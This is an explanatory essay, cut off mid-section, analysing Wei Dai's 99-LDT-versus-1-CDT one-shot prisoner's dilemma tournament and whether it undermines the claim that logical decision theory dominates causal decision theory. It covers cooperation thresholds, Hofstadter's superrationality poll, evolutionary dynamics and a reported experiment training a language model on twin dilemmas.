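# Does logical decision theory lose to causal decision theory in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament? Scores, opponents and fair comparison

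## The prisoner's dilemma and the two decision theories

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker gave the game its name and the story of two prisoners in separate cells who must each decide whether to confess. In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round.

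Causal decision theory (CDT) and logical decision theory (LDT) are theories of rational choice that recommend different choices in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. According to CDT, an agent should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. LDT is a newer family of theories, according to which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. In one thought experiment, 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play a tournament of one-shot dilemmas.

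### The payoffs and the case for defecting

Four payoffs describe the game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation). After mutual cooperation each player gets R (the reward), and after mutual defection each gets P (the punishment). A player who cooperates against a defector gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Here are the payoffs for T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, with the row player's score first:

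| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 3 and cooperating scores 2. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it scores higher in both cases. A good part of this argument's appeal is that it requires no assumptions about what the other player will do or whether they are rational. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. But two players who both follow the argument score 1 each, when they would score 2 each if both cooperated.

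Dominance depends only on the order of the payoffs, but their sizes matter once probabilities are involved. With these payoffs, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own score (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and the other player's cooperation always adds 2 (2 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 1).

LDT's defenders object to the step in the dominance argument that compares the two acts while holding the other player's move fixed, first at "cooperate" and then at "defect". If the two players' moves must be the same, the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects will never happen, and these are half of the outcomes in the comparison.

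### What each theory holds fixed

CDT and LDT agents both maximise expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. To do this, an agent has to consider what would happen under each act, including the acts it will not take. The theories differ over what the agent should hold fixed when it considers each act.

A CDT agent evaluates each possible act by holding fixed everything that came before it and working out what the act would cause. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses voting to illustrate how LDT differs. A CDT agent deciding whether to vote imagines the count changing by one. An LDT agent that believes 900 other people are deciding by a sufficiently similar algorithm imagines all of their votes changing together with its own.

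Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put both rules into nearly the same formula. For an agent with nothing to observe before it chooses, the rules are

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G})=a)\big)$$

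P is the agent's probability distribution over how the world might be, G is a graph of which variables depend on which, V is the value of the outcome, and argmax picks the option a with the highest expected value. The do operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes the variables downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. The CDT formula sets ACT, the agent's physical act. The FDT formula (functional decision theory is one member of the LDT family) sets the output of the decision function that the agent is running. The underlining marks that output as a variable in the agent's own model, which the agent can reason about before knowing its value.

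A CDT agent always treats a separated opponent's move as fixed, since nothing the agent does causes that move, while an LDT agent treats it as fixed only when the move doesn't depend on the output of the LDT agent's own algorithm.

A player's move can depend on an algorithm in another room through what Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence." They give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows the same, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic, though neither calculator affects the other. Agents are correlated in this sense when their choices match because they run the same or relevantly similar algorithms.

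A mere statistical correlation does not count as a logical connection. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, swapping the Paris one for a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink. This separates LDT from evidential decision theory (EDT), an older rival to CDT, in which an agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. In the textbook case against EDT, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Under the standard version of EDT, an agent gives up smoking and gains nothing by it, while CDT and LDT agents smoke.

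LDT has a real weakness here, which its proponents admit. An algorithm that outputs "defect" on some input does so by logical necessity, so imagining that it cooperates is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 has a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. There is also no general method for drawing the graph G when it has to include logical dependencies, although Pearl supplied one for causes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The gap does no harm when the opponent is an exact twin, because the description of the case stipulates the dependence, but when the opponent is a stranger who reasons in a roughly similar way, much depends on how one fills it.

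The family's three main members are timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. In timeless decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky, the agent adds the unknown results of computations to an ordinary causal graph and treats its own decision as one of those results. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent doesn't update on its observations before choosing, but picks a whole policy that maps everything it might observe to acts. The two theories differ in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the agent loses the toss, the predictor asks it for money. If the agent wins, the predictor gives it a far larger sum, but only if it is an agent that would have paid after a loss. A timeless agent refuses to pay once it has seen that it lost, so it would receive nothing on a win. Functional decision theory was an attempt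 to state both approaches in a general form. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of this work appeared, records that Dai declined to co-author the 2017 paper because he wanted a theory closer to EDT in spirit. Despite these differences, all three kinds of agent cooperate against an exact twin when there is nothing to observe beforehand.

### Playing an exact twin

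Suppose the opponent is a psychological twin, who reasons in the same way from the same considerations in a separate room, and both players know it. Let q be the probability that a CDT agent gives to its twin's cooperating. Because the agent cannot affect the twin, q is the same whichever act it considers:

$$\text{cooperate: } 2q + 0(1-q) = 2q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$$

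Defecting comes out ahead by 1 for every value of q. The agent defects, the twin reasons identically and defects, and each gets 1.

An LDT agent playing against its twin intervenes on the output of the function that both players are computing. If it sets the output to "cooperate", both cooperate and get 2 each, while "defect" makes both defect and get 1 each. The agent therefore cooperates, and so does its twin.

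Both camps accept these scores but disagree about whether the CDT agent could ever have scored 2. David Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed CDT, thought it couldn't. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he held that defecting is rational however alike the players are and however sure they are of deciding alike, because neither player's choice changes the other's move. The LDT side can answer that the CDT agent's calculation doesn't match its situation. A CDT agent that starts out undecided, with q at one half, values defecting at 2 and then gets 1. (Arbital makes this complaint about CDT in another problem, and notes that a causal theorist can let the agent update on its suspected choice and recalculate.) Neither reply settles much, because each side assumes its own view of what may be held fixed.

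### When the other player only probably matches

Exact twins are rare, so suppose that the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, whichever choice that is, and that the match comes from similar reasoning. On the logical view the two options are worth

$$\text{cooperate: } 2r + 0(1-r) = 2r \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1r + 3(1-r) = 3 - 2r$$

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 2r > 3 − 2r, that is, when r > 3/4. At r = 0.9, cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting yields 1.2. At r = 3/4, both yield 1.5. At r = 1/2, where one player's choice is no evidence about the other's, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 2. A CDT agent defects at every value of r.

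A match rate of 3/4 is easier to reach than it may sound. Unrelated coin-tossers match half the time, so an opponent who has a 50 percent chance of being an exact twin, and otherwise tosses a coin, already sits on the threshold (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). For payoffs in general the condition is

$$r > \frac{T-S}{(T-S)+(R-P)}$$

so the bar drops as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable relative to mutual defection. Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, gives a case with payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, and suggests that even a small chance of similar reasoning might be enough there. The formula bears him out: the threshold is 0.505, barely better than chance. The derivation does treat r as given, though, and finding r for two actual reasoners is the hard part. In the same introduction, last edited in 2018, Yudkowsky wrote that the dilemma with probabilistic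 beliefs still awaited a formal analysis in LDT.

### Newcomb's problem

The dispute over scores began with a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change their contents, and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. An LDT agent treats the prediction and its choice as depending on the same decision function. It takes only the opaque box because it expects an average of $990,000 from doing so, compared with $11,000 from taking both. Most one-boxers get $1,000,000 and most two-boxers get $1,000,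 and philosophers still disagree about whether this counts against two-boxing.

Lewis concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, which counts as defecting, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone. The other prisoner fills the predictor's role, but he need not predict anything, as long as his choice is a good enough guide to one's own. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, have argued that the puzzles differ in important ways, but the payoffs at least correspond. Defecting adds a fixed 1, corresponding to the thousand, and the other player's cooperation adds a fixed 2, corresponding to the million.

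The 3/4 threshold also follows from Lewis's paper. He calculated that declining the thousand has the higher expected value when the average reliability of the match exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. This threshold is 0.5005 for prizes of a thousand and a million, and 3/4 for prizes of 1 and 2. His formula uses an average because the match may be more reliable after one choice than after the other, and with these payoffs only the average matters.

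However, he was calculating expected value the evidential way, which counts any correlation, and he would have defected regardless. An LDT agent can use the same calculation only for matches that come from its own way of deciding. Technically Exists' *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mentions a predictor that works from an agent's date of birth. Such a predictor might be very accurate, but its forecasts would stay the same if the agent's decision function had a different output. An LDT agent would have no reason to cooperate with an opponent who matched it 90 percent of the time on a basis like that.

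### When an LDT agent defects

An LDT agent defects when it knows that its opponent's move does not depend on the output of the agent's algorithm. Against DefectBot, a simple program that always defects, it compares 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defects. It does the same against any other player it knows will defect regardless, including a CDT agent in a one-shot dilemma. It also defects against a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 instead of 2. Yudkowsky describes a program called PrudentBot that defects against programs that always defect or always cooperate, and still cooperates with copies of itself, though it has the advantage of reading its opponent's code before it moves.

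Without that advantage, even two LDT agents can defect against each other. Yudkowsky says this could happen, for example, if they don't know that they are both LDT agents, don't know that the other knows this, or don't trust their predictions of each other enough.

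## The tournament and its scores

An LDT agent outscores a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, and the two do equally well in the smoking lesion problem. Proponents of LDT concluded from results like these that LDT does at least as well as CDT on every fair problem and better on some.

Arbital's *Fair problem class* defines a problem as fair when the payoffs depend only on the agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. For example, it is fair to offer $10 to anyone who chooses X, but not to offer it only to agents that choose X because it comes first in the alphabet, since the payoff would then depend on how they made the choice.

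No decision theory can win in every setting, since a mind reader could always give a million dollars to the followers of one theory and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory wins everywhere, but say that functional decision theory appears superior to its rivals when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They also report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which functional decision theory loses to a rival.

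The argument that LDT dominates CDT, much as defecting dominates cooperating in the payoff table, rests on two classes of problem. When the results depend only on what an agent physically does, CDT agents earn as much as any other agent, and LDT agents supposedly do just as well. LDT agents can supposedly also handle problems in which the results depend on predictions of the agent's choice or on other runs of its algorithm. But a single exception would defeat the claim of dominance, and Arbital's introduction for philosophers says only that LDT comes "very close to dominating" CDT.

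### Wei Dai's counterexample

Wei Dai, who had himself proposed updateless decision theory, offered an exception. In his example, 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and the CDT agent comes out ahead. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, wrote up the example in July of that year, so he knew of it before he published the paper with Soares. His description takes only a few sentences and leaves some of the assumptions unstated. Here is what the result needs:

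- Every agent plays every other agent once, and learns nothing in one game that it could use in the next.
- The tournament is anonymous. No agent knows which kind of opponent it is facing, and no agent can read its opponent's code.
- The LDT agents know the make-up of the pool, 99 of one kind and one of the other.
- The LDT agents are correlated with each other, closely enough that they all make the same move.
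- The CDT agent is not correlated with them. Its move would stay the same if theirs changed, and theirs would stay the same if its move changed.
- Each agent wants the highest possible score for itself and has no interest in anyone else's score or in its own rank.

The CDT agent's lead depends on the players being anonymous, because an LDT agent defects against a player it knows is a CDT agent. Assuming that all 99 LDT agents make the same choice is generous, because LDT has no settled account of when two merely similar algorithms depend on each other. The assumption is easiest to accept if the 99 are copies of one program.

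The CDT agent defects whatever it believes about its opponents, so it doesn't need to know how many LDT agents are in the pool, or even that it is the only agent not using LDT.

### The round robin

Each of the 100 agents plays 99 games, with possible payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in each. The CDT agent plays 99 LDT agents once each, and each LDT agent plays the 98 other LDT agents and the CDT agent once each.

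| | LDT agents cooperate | LDT agents defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Each LDT agent** | 98 × 2 + 0 = 196 | 98 × 1 + 1 = 99 |
| **The CDT agent (defects)** | 99 × 3 = 297 | 99 × 1 = 99 |

The LDT agents cooperate, so the CDT agent scores 297 and each LDT agent scores 196, a gap of 101 points. The CDT agent averages 3 points per game, and each LDT agent averages about 1.98.

An LDT agent is choosing between the two numbers in its own row. It can't tell its opponents apart, so it has no basis for treating any game differently, and the other 98 LDT agents make whatever move its algorithm outputs. If it cooperates instead of defecting, it loses 1 point against the CDT agent (0 instead of 1) and gains 1 point in each of the other 98 games (2 instead of 1). The net gain is 97 points, so one CDT agent is far from enough to change the decision. Cooperation also passes the threshold for a probable match,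 which is 0.75. The opponent makes the same move in 98 of 99 games if the LDT agent cooperates and in all 99 if it defects, an average of about 0.995.

The CDT agent faces 99 moves that it can't affect, so defecting earns it 1 point more than cooperating in each game, or 99 more in all, whatever the others do. LDT's defenders accept this calculation because the CDT agent is uncorrelated with its opponents.

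The two sides disagree about what an LDT agent could have scored. A causal decision theorist would hold the other 98 LDT agents fixed at "cooperate" and calculate that a lone defector among them would score 98 × 3 + 1 = 295, which is 99 more than the 196 each LDT agent scored. The LDT side replies that a lone defector is impossible here, because the LDT agents all run the same algorithm and it can't give two different outputs to the same question. On this view, if one LDT agent defected, they all would, and each would score 99.

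The CDT agent's presence also lowers the total score. If all 100 entrants were LDT agents, each would score 198. A CDT agent replacing one of them would score 99 points more than that LDT agent, but the other 99 agents would each lose 2 points, a combined loss of 198.

### The same 98 opponents

Yudkowsky notes a flaw in the comparison. The CDT agent plays 99 LDT agents, while each LDT agent plays 98 LDT agents and the CDT agent. Since the CDT agent always defects, the LDT agents have a slightly worse set of opponents, which might explain part of the gap in scores.

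He repairs the example with a game that he calls "Me and 98 LDT agents in a PD tournament." One place is open, and the other 98 entrants are always LDT agents. First a CDT agent takes the open place, and then, in a separate run, an LDT agent does. The opponents cooperate in both runs, so the scores are

$$\text{CDT agent: } 98 \times 3 = 294 \qquad\qquad \text{LDT agent: } 98 \times 2 = 196$$

The gap narrows from 101 points to 98 because each agent plays one game fewer than in the original tournament. The CDT agent no longer plays a game in which it scored 3, and the LDT agent no longer plays the CDT agent, against which it scored 0. The mismatch in opponents therefore accounts for only 3 points of the original gap, and the counterexample remains almost as strong.

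The two runs also differ in what an agent would score by defecting. Any agent that cooperates in the open place scores 196. A CDT agent that defects there scores 294, but an LDT agent that defected would score only 98, because its opponents would defect too. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the game is unfair to the LDT agent. He adds that a logical agent would score as well as the CDT agent if its algorithm were just different enough that the others would not defect along with it. He concedes, however, that the game would count as fair under CDT, and that it looks like a natural situation in which a CDT agent could get the higher payoff.

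### Whether the LDT agents are losing

Jaime Sevilla, commenting under the article, denied that LDT loses here. With the same payoffs of 2, 3, 0 and 1, he calculated that an LDT agent gets 198 by cooperating in every round and would get 100 by defecting.

His figures don't fit this pool. A score of 198 requires 99 cooperating opponents, and an LDT agent in the tournament has only 98. His other figure, 100, is also wrong, because 99 games of mutual defection give 99 points. With the correct figures of 196 and 99, his point still holds, because cooperating gives the LDT agents almost twice what defecting would.

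Sevilla also wrote that a CDT agent in the LDT agent's place would win only 100. That is roughly right if CDT agents replace all 99 LDT agents, because everyone then defects and scores 99, but it is wrong if a CDT agent replaces only one. That agent would defect against 98 LDT agents who still cooperate, score 1 point against the other CDT agent, and finish with 295. How LDT compares with CDT on this test therefore depends on how many agents change theory at once, and a single agent deciding which theory to follow might reasonably care more about the case in which it alone changes.

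An agent can score less than a rival without scoring less than it could have. Honest taxpayers may end up poorer than a neighbour who evades tax, but still be far better off than if nobody paid. The LDT agents are in a similar position relative to the CDT agent. The comparison is imperfect, because a taxpayer could presumably evade tax without everyone else doing the same, whereas if one LDT agent defected, the others would too. A causal decision theorist will say that each LDT agent could also defect without changing the others' moves.

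Sevilla considered a version in which only rank matters, with a payoff of 1 for outscoring the CDT agent and 0 otherwise. The LDT agents can't win this version, because they finish 101 points behind if they cooperate and tie at 99 if they defect. He called it rigged and observed that a CDT agent facing the same task couldn't win either. With the ordinary payoffs, an LDT agent has no reason to give up 97 points just to erase the CDT agent's lead.

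Sevilla's objection is a good defence of the LDT agents' choice, but it doesn't support the claim that LDT dominates. That claim is about how different agents score on the same problem, and in the repaired game the CDT agent scores 98 points more. LDT's proponents rely on the same kind of comparison in Newcomb's problem, so they can't reject it in the tournament without explaining how the two cases differ.

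### The puzzle in 2023

Wei Dai returned to the example seven years after Yudkowsky's article, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He listed seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. One of them, 2TDT-1CDT, is named after a three-player game he had described in 2009, which has two timeless agents and one causal agent.

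In the 2023 version, a large population consists mostly of timeless or updateless agents, with a few CDT agents among them. Nobody knows who the CDT agents are. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the CDT agents do better. Dai asks, "What does this imply?" but gives no answer.

Random pairing changes little in the arithmetic. If the population is the pool of 99 and one, the CDT agent is certain to meet an LDT agent and scores 3. An LDT agent meets another LDT agent with probability 98/99, so its expected score is

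$$\tfrac{98}{99} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{99} \times 0 \approx 1.98$$

These are the per-game averages from the round robin, in which every agent plays all of its possible pairings. The random version makes the one-shot condition easier to satisfy, because an agent that plays only once has no earlier games to learn from.

Dai raised the problem because he had doubts about how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had presented functional decision theory. He thought it had perhaps been a mistake to offer the theory as a clear advance, when the same work could have been presented to academic philosophers as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. He softened the criticism because he couldn't recall objecting when the institute sent him drafts. In the comments on the post, he explained that the tournament in particular troubled him because, if a CDT agent among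 many updateless agents has good reason to stay as it is, a major argument for the newer theory no longer holds.

Several readers thought the problem was less serious. One called it a special case of a familiar advantage, in which other players believe they are correlated with you while you know they aren't. Another compared the CDT agent's position to being able to trick an opponent about your code, and didn't see why that should count against LDT.

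Dai replied that the example involves no trickery, because every agent knows that the population includes a CDT agent and has the right amount of uncertainty about which one it is. He is correct, at least for the 99-to-1 pool as described. An LDT agent there assigns a probability of 1/99 to facing the CDT agent and expects to score nothing if it does, but it cooperates because the other 98 games are worth more. It finishes 101 points behind the CDT agent even though all its beliefs are true.

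## How the mix of opponents decides who scores more

With 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent in the pool, an LDT agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 98. The margin shrinks as CDT agents replace LDT agents, and with enough CDT agents in the pool, the LDT agents do better by defecting too.

### The cooperation threshold

Suppose the pool is large and anonymous, with a share p of LDT agents. The rest are CDT agents, who defect. As before, the LDT agents know the mix and all make the same move. Because removing one agent from a large pool hardly changes the mix, LDT and CDT agents both meet an LDT opponent with probability of about p.

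If an LDT agent cooperates, so do all the other LDT agents. It scores R when it meets one of them and S when it meets a CDT agent. If it defects, everyone in the pool defects and it scores P in every game. Its two options are worth

$$\text{cooperate: } pR + (1-p)S = 2p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } P = 1$$

so it cooperates when

$$p > \frac{P-S}{R-S} = \frac{1}{2}$$

LDT agents therefore cooperate when they make up more than half of the pool. An agent unsure of the mix can use the share it expects, because the value of cooperating rises linearly with p.

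This agrees with the 3/4 threshold for a probable match. The average match rate in this pool is (1 + p)/2, which exceeds 3/4 exactly when p exceeds 1/2.

T doesn't appear in the threshold because an LDT agent that must pick one move or the other never gets to defect against a cooperator in this pool. The threshold depends on how much players gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, compared with how much a cooperator loses to a defector. With Yudkowsky's payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/100, so LDT agents would cooperate even in a pool where 98 percent of the players defect.

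### The gap between the scores

Above the threshold, a CDT agent scores T against each LDT agent and P against each CDT agent, an average of 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. An LDT agent averages 2p. The difference is

$$p(T-R) + (1-p)(P-S) = 1$$

The CDT agent scores exactly 1 point more per game than the LDT agent at every mix above the threshold. A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain why the gap stays constant. Bill and Rose each own a cap, would prefer the other's colour, and must decide whether to keep their own cap or give it away. If they value their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Giving away a cap lowers the giver's payoff by 1, whatever the other person does. Above the threshold, LDT agents in the anonymous pool always give their caps away and CDT agents never do, but both are equally likely to receive one.

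With other payoffs, the gap can vary with the mix, but it always lies between P − S and T − R, which are both positive in any prisoner's dilemma.

Below the threshold, everyone defects and everyone scores 1. Here are the average scores per game at several mixes:

| Share of LDT agents | Each LDT agent | Each CDT agent | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51% | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.51 |
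| 75% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.98 | 1.99 |

Within one anonymous pool, LDT agents can at best tie with CDT agents, by defecting. Both kinds face the same mix of moves, and a defector scores more than a cooperator against any given move. Correlation helps LDT agents by letting them cooperate with each other, but in an anonymous pool CDT agents receive just as much of that cooperation.

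The pool as a whole scores more when it contains more LDT agents. The average score per agent is 1 + p above the threshold and 1 below it. An LDT agent in a pool that is 90 percent LDT scores 1.8 a game, which is more than the 1 that a CDT agent scores in a pool that is 40 percent LDT. Whether whole pools are the right things to compare is a separate dispute.

### The threshold in a pool of 100

In small pools, the calculation needs a slight correction because an agent doesn't play against itself. In a round robin of 100 agents, of whom n are LDT agents, each LDT agent meets n − 1 other LDT agents. It scores 2(n − 1) over its 99 games if it cooperates and 99 if it defects. LDT agents therefore defect when there are 50 of them, because cooperating would score 98, and cooperate when there are 51, because cooperating scores 100.

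In a pool with 51 LDT agents, a CDT agent plays 51 cooperators and 48 other defectors, and scores 3 × 51 + 48 = 201. When an LDT agent replaces one of 50 CDT agents and this leads the LDT agents to cooperate, nearly all of the benefit goes to the remaining CDT agents, which still defect. Each of them goes from 99 points to 201, while each of the original LDT agents goes from 99 to 100.

The gap is 101 points here, the same as with 99 LDT agents and every number in between. A CDT agent gains 1 point in each of its 99 games by defecting, and 2 more in total because it meets one more cooperator than an LDT agent does.

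Near the threshold, cooperation depends heavily on the assumption that the LDT agents all choose alike. If one of the 51 reasoned a little differently and defected, the other 50 would score 98 each by cooperating, less than they would get from universal defection. The original tournament has far more room for error, because about half of the 99 LDT agents could defect before the rest would do better by defecting too.

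### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The AI researcher Hofstadter ran a game of this kind with twenty friends, and reported the result first in his *Scientific American* column of June 1983 and later in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote to each friend asking them to telephone him with one move, C or D, that would count against all nineteen others. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0, so each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. The players couldn't consult each other. He told them to make as much money as they could for themselves and not to worry about who came first, which is also how the agents in the tournament behave.

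Hofstadter hoped most of the players would cooperate. He argued that if reasoning determines an answer, all rational players will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Each player should therefore compare the outcome if everyone cooperates with the outcome if everyone defects, and cooperate. He called players who reason this way, and who rely on each other to do so, "superrational". The idea later helped inspire timeless and updateless decision theory.

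Fourteen of the twenty players defected. Each defector got $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator got $3 from each of the five other cooperators and nothing from the defectors, for a total of $15.

With these payoffs, correlated players in a large pool do better by cooperating if they make up more than 1/3 of it. In a group of twenty, n correlated players benefit when 3(n − 1) exceeds 19, which takes at least eight of them, and there were only six cooperators. Even if those six had been perfect copies of one another, LDT agents in their position who knew the numbers would have defected, because universal defection would have given them $19 each.

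The players who cooperated weren't copies, and their reasons had little in common. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather fall for the Brooklyn Bridge swindle than run it. Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Hofstadter complained that people were cooperating for the wrong reasons. So the poll is poor evidence about how logical agents fare. But it shows how hard it is to know p in practice, since even Hofstadter, who picked the players and designed the game, misjudged what most of them would do.

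Some of the defectors gave the causal argument almost word for word. Sidney Nagel reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Scott Buresh came closer to the logical view. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. Then he worked out his best reply to that number and defected. He had used his own thinking to predict the others, but didn't consider that they might take the same final step.

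Morgan's coin raises the question of whether logical agents could do better by randomising. When both players in a pair are superrational and cooperate with probability c, Hofstadter calculated that each expects 1 + 3c − c² dollars. This keeps rising until c reaches 1, so they should always cooperate. Mixed pools are less simple. If a share p of a large pool is logical and each logical agent randomises separately, its expected payoff in his game is

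$$1 + (4p-1)c - pc^2$$

For values of p between 1/4 and 1/2, the logical agents' expected score is highest when they cooperate only some of the time. At p = 0.3, the best value of c is 1/3, though it earns just 3 cents more than always defecting. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected score is 1 + (2p − 1)c, which is linear in c, so randomising never beats the better of always cooperating and always defecting. Randomising also never puts logical agents ahead of causal ones in an anonymous pool, because any amount of cooperation gives up some payoff that a defector keeps.

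### When higher scorers multiply

So far the mix has been fixed. In evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, agents with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and the mix changes from one generation to the next.

Suppose the anonymous pool starts with mostly LDT agents, and that each kind grows in proportion to its average score. The CDT agents score 1 point more per game, so their share rises. It keeps rising until the LDT share has fallen to 1/2. The LDT agents then stop cooperating, everyone scores 1, and neither kind has an advantage. In the usual equation for this process, the rate of change of p is p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference between the two scores:

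$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\big(2p - (1+2p)\big) = -p(1-p) \quad \text{for } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and zero at or below 1/2.

The LDT share stops at one half only if the population changes gradually. If each generation replaces the last all at once, a population that begins at 99 percent LDT falls to about 53 percent after ten generations. The LDT agents are in the majority, so they cooperate once more, and the eleventh generation is only 36 percent LDT. The share stays at that level because everyone now defects.

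In both versions, the average score falls from nearly 2 to 1. The CDT agents' advantage came from the LDT agents' cooperation, which has stopped, so they end with a third of what the first of them earned. Their lower score doesn't help the LDT agents recover. Below one half, only chance can raise the LDT agents' share, and if it rose above one half, they would start cooperating and lose ground again. In a small population where chance alone decided what happened below one half, they would be more likely to die out than to take over.

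The same question came up in 2009, when Dai and Yudkowsky were discussing Dai's three-player example on LessWrong. Yudkowsky wondered whether timeless agents might defect unconditionally on seeing a CDT player, so that nobody would have a reason to send one. Another commenter replied that CDT agents might come from a process that doesn't respond to incentives, since it could be evolution or chance. The commenter imagined two parallel universes, each with a large population of timeless agents. In one, a timeless agent called Alice is born. In the other, a random mutation produces Bob, who looks like everyone else but uses CDT. Both play many blind prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours, and Bob does much better than Alice. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, he scores 3 a game and she scores 2. The commenter then asked what would keep the number of Bobs small.

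By the arithmetic above, nothing does until the Bobs make up half of the population. Yudkowsky had tentatively suggested that timeless agents might set a "minimum cooperator frequency threshold", so that they would all start defecting as soon as any noticeable group did. He said he was highly unsure of this, partly because nobody had worked out who "goes first" among timeless agents, meaning whose policy the others have to take as given.

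If the agents set such a threshold at 95 percent, Bobs would multiply until they made up 5 percent of the population. Everyone would then defect and the Bobs would stop gaining. This protects the timeless agents' share of the population, but they would get 1 point a game when cooperating would still earn them 1.9. The policy makes sense if it discourages someone from sending in defectors, or if the agents care about their numbers in later generations. An agent that wants only the best score for itself in the present game has neither reason, and a mutation can't be discouraged anyway.

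Training a language model can also select by individual score. In August 2026, researchers gave Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 32 prompts that each described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. In half of the prompts, the payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, which are the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0 with one point subtracted from each. In the other half, the temptation (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator) was 10 instead of 2. The model produced sixteen answers to each prompt, and the researchers graded each answer by the average points its move would earn against the other fifteen. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and weakened those below it. If the temptation is 2 and 90 percent of a large group cooperates, a cooperating answer earns 0.8 and a defecting one earns 1.8, so training favours defection even though a group of cooperators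 earns more than a group of defectors. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers had designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they thought companies were very unlikely to train commercial models on such exact twin dilemmas. They expected the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in ordinary multi-agent training, and thought that other training might easily override it.

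### Three players at a time

In a two-player game, an LDT agent that could read its opponent's code would defect against a CDT agent. In 2011, the LessWrong contributor orthonormal described a three-player game in which reading code isn't enough to stop defectors from profiting.

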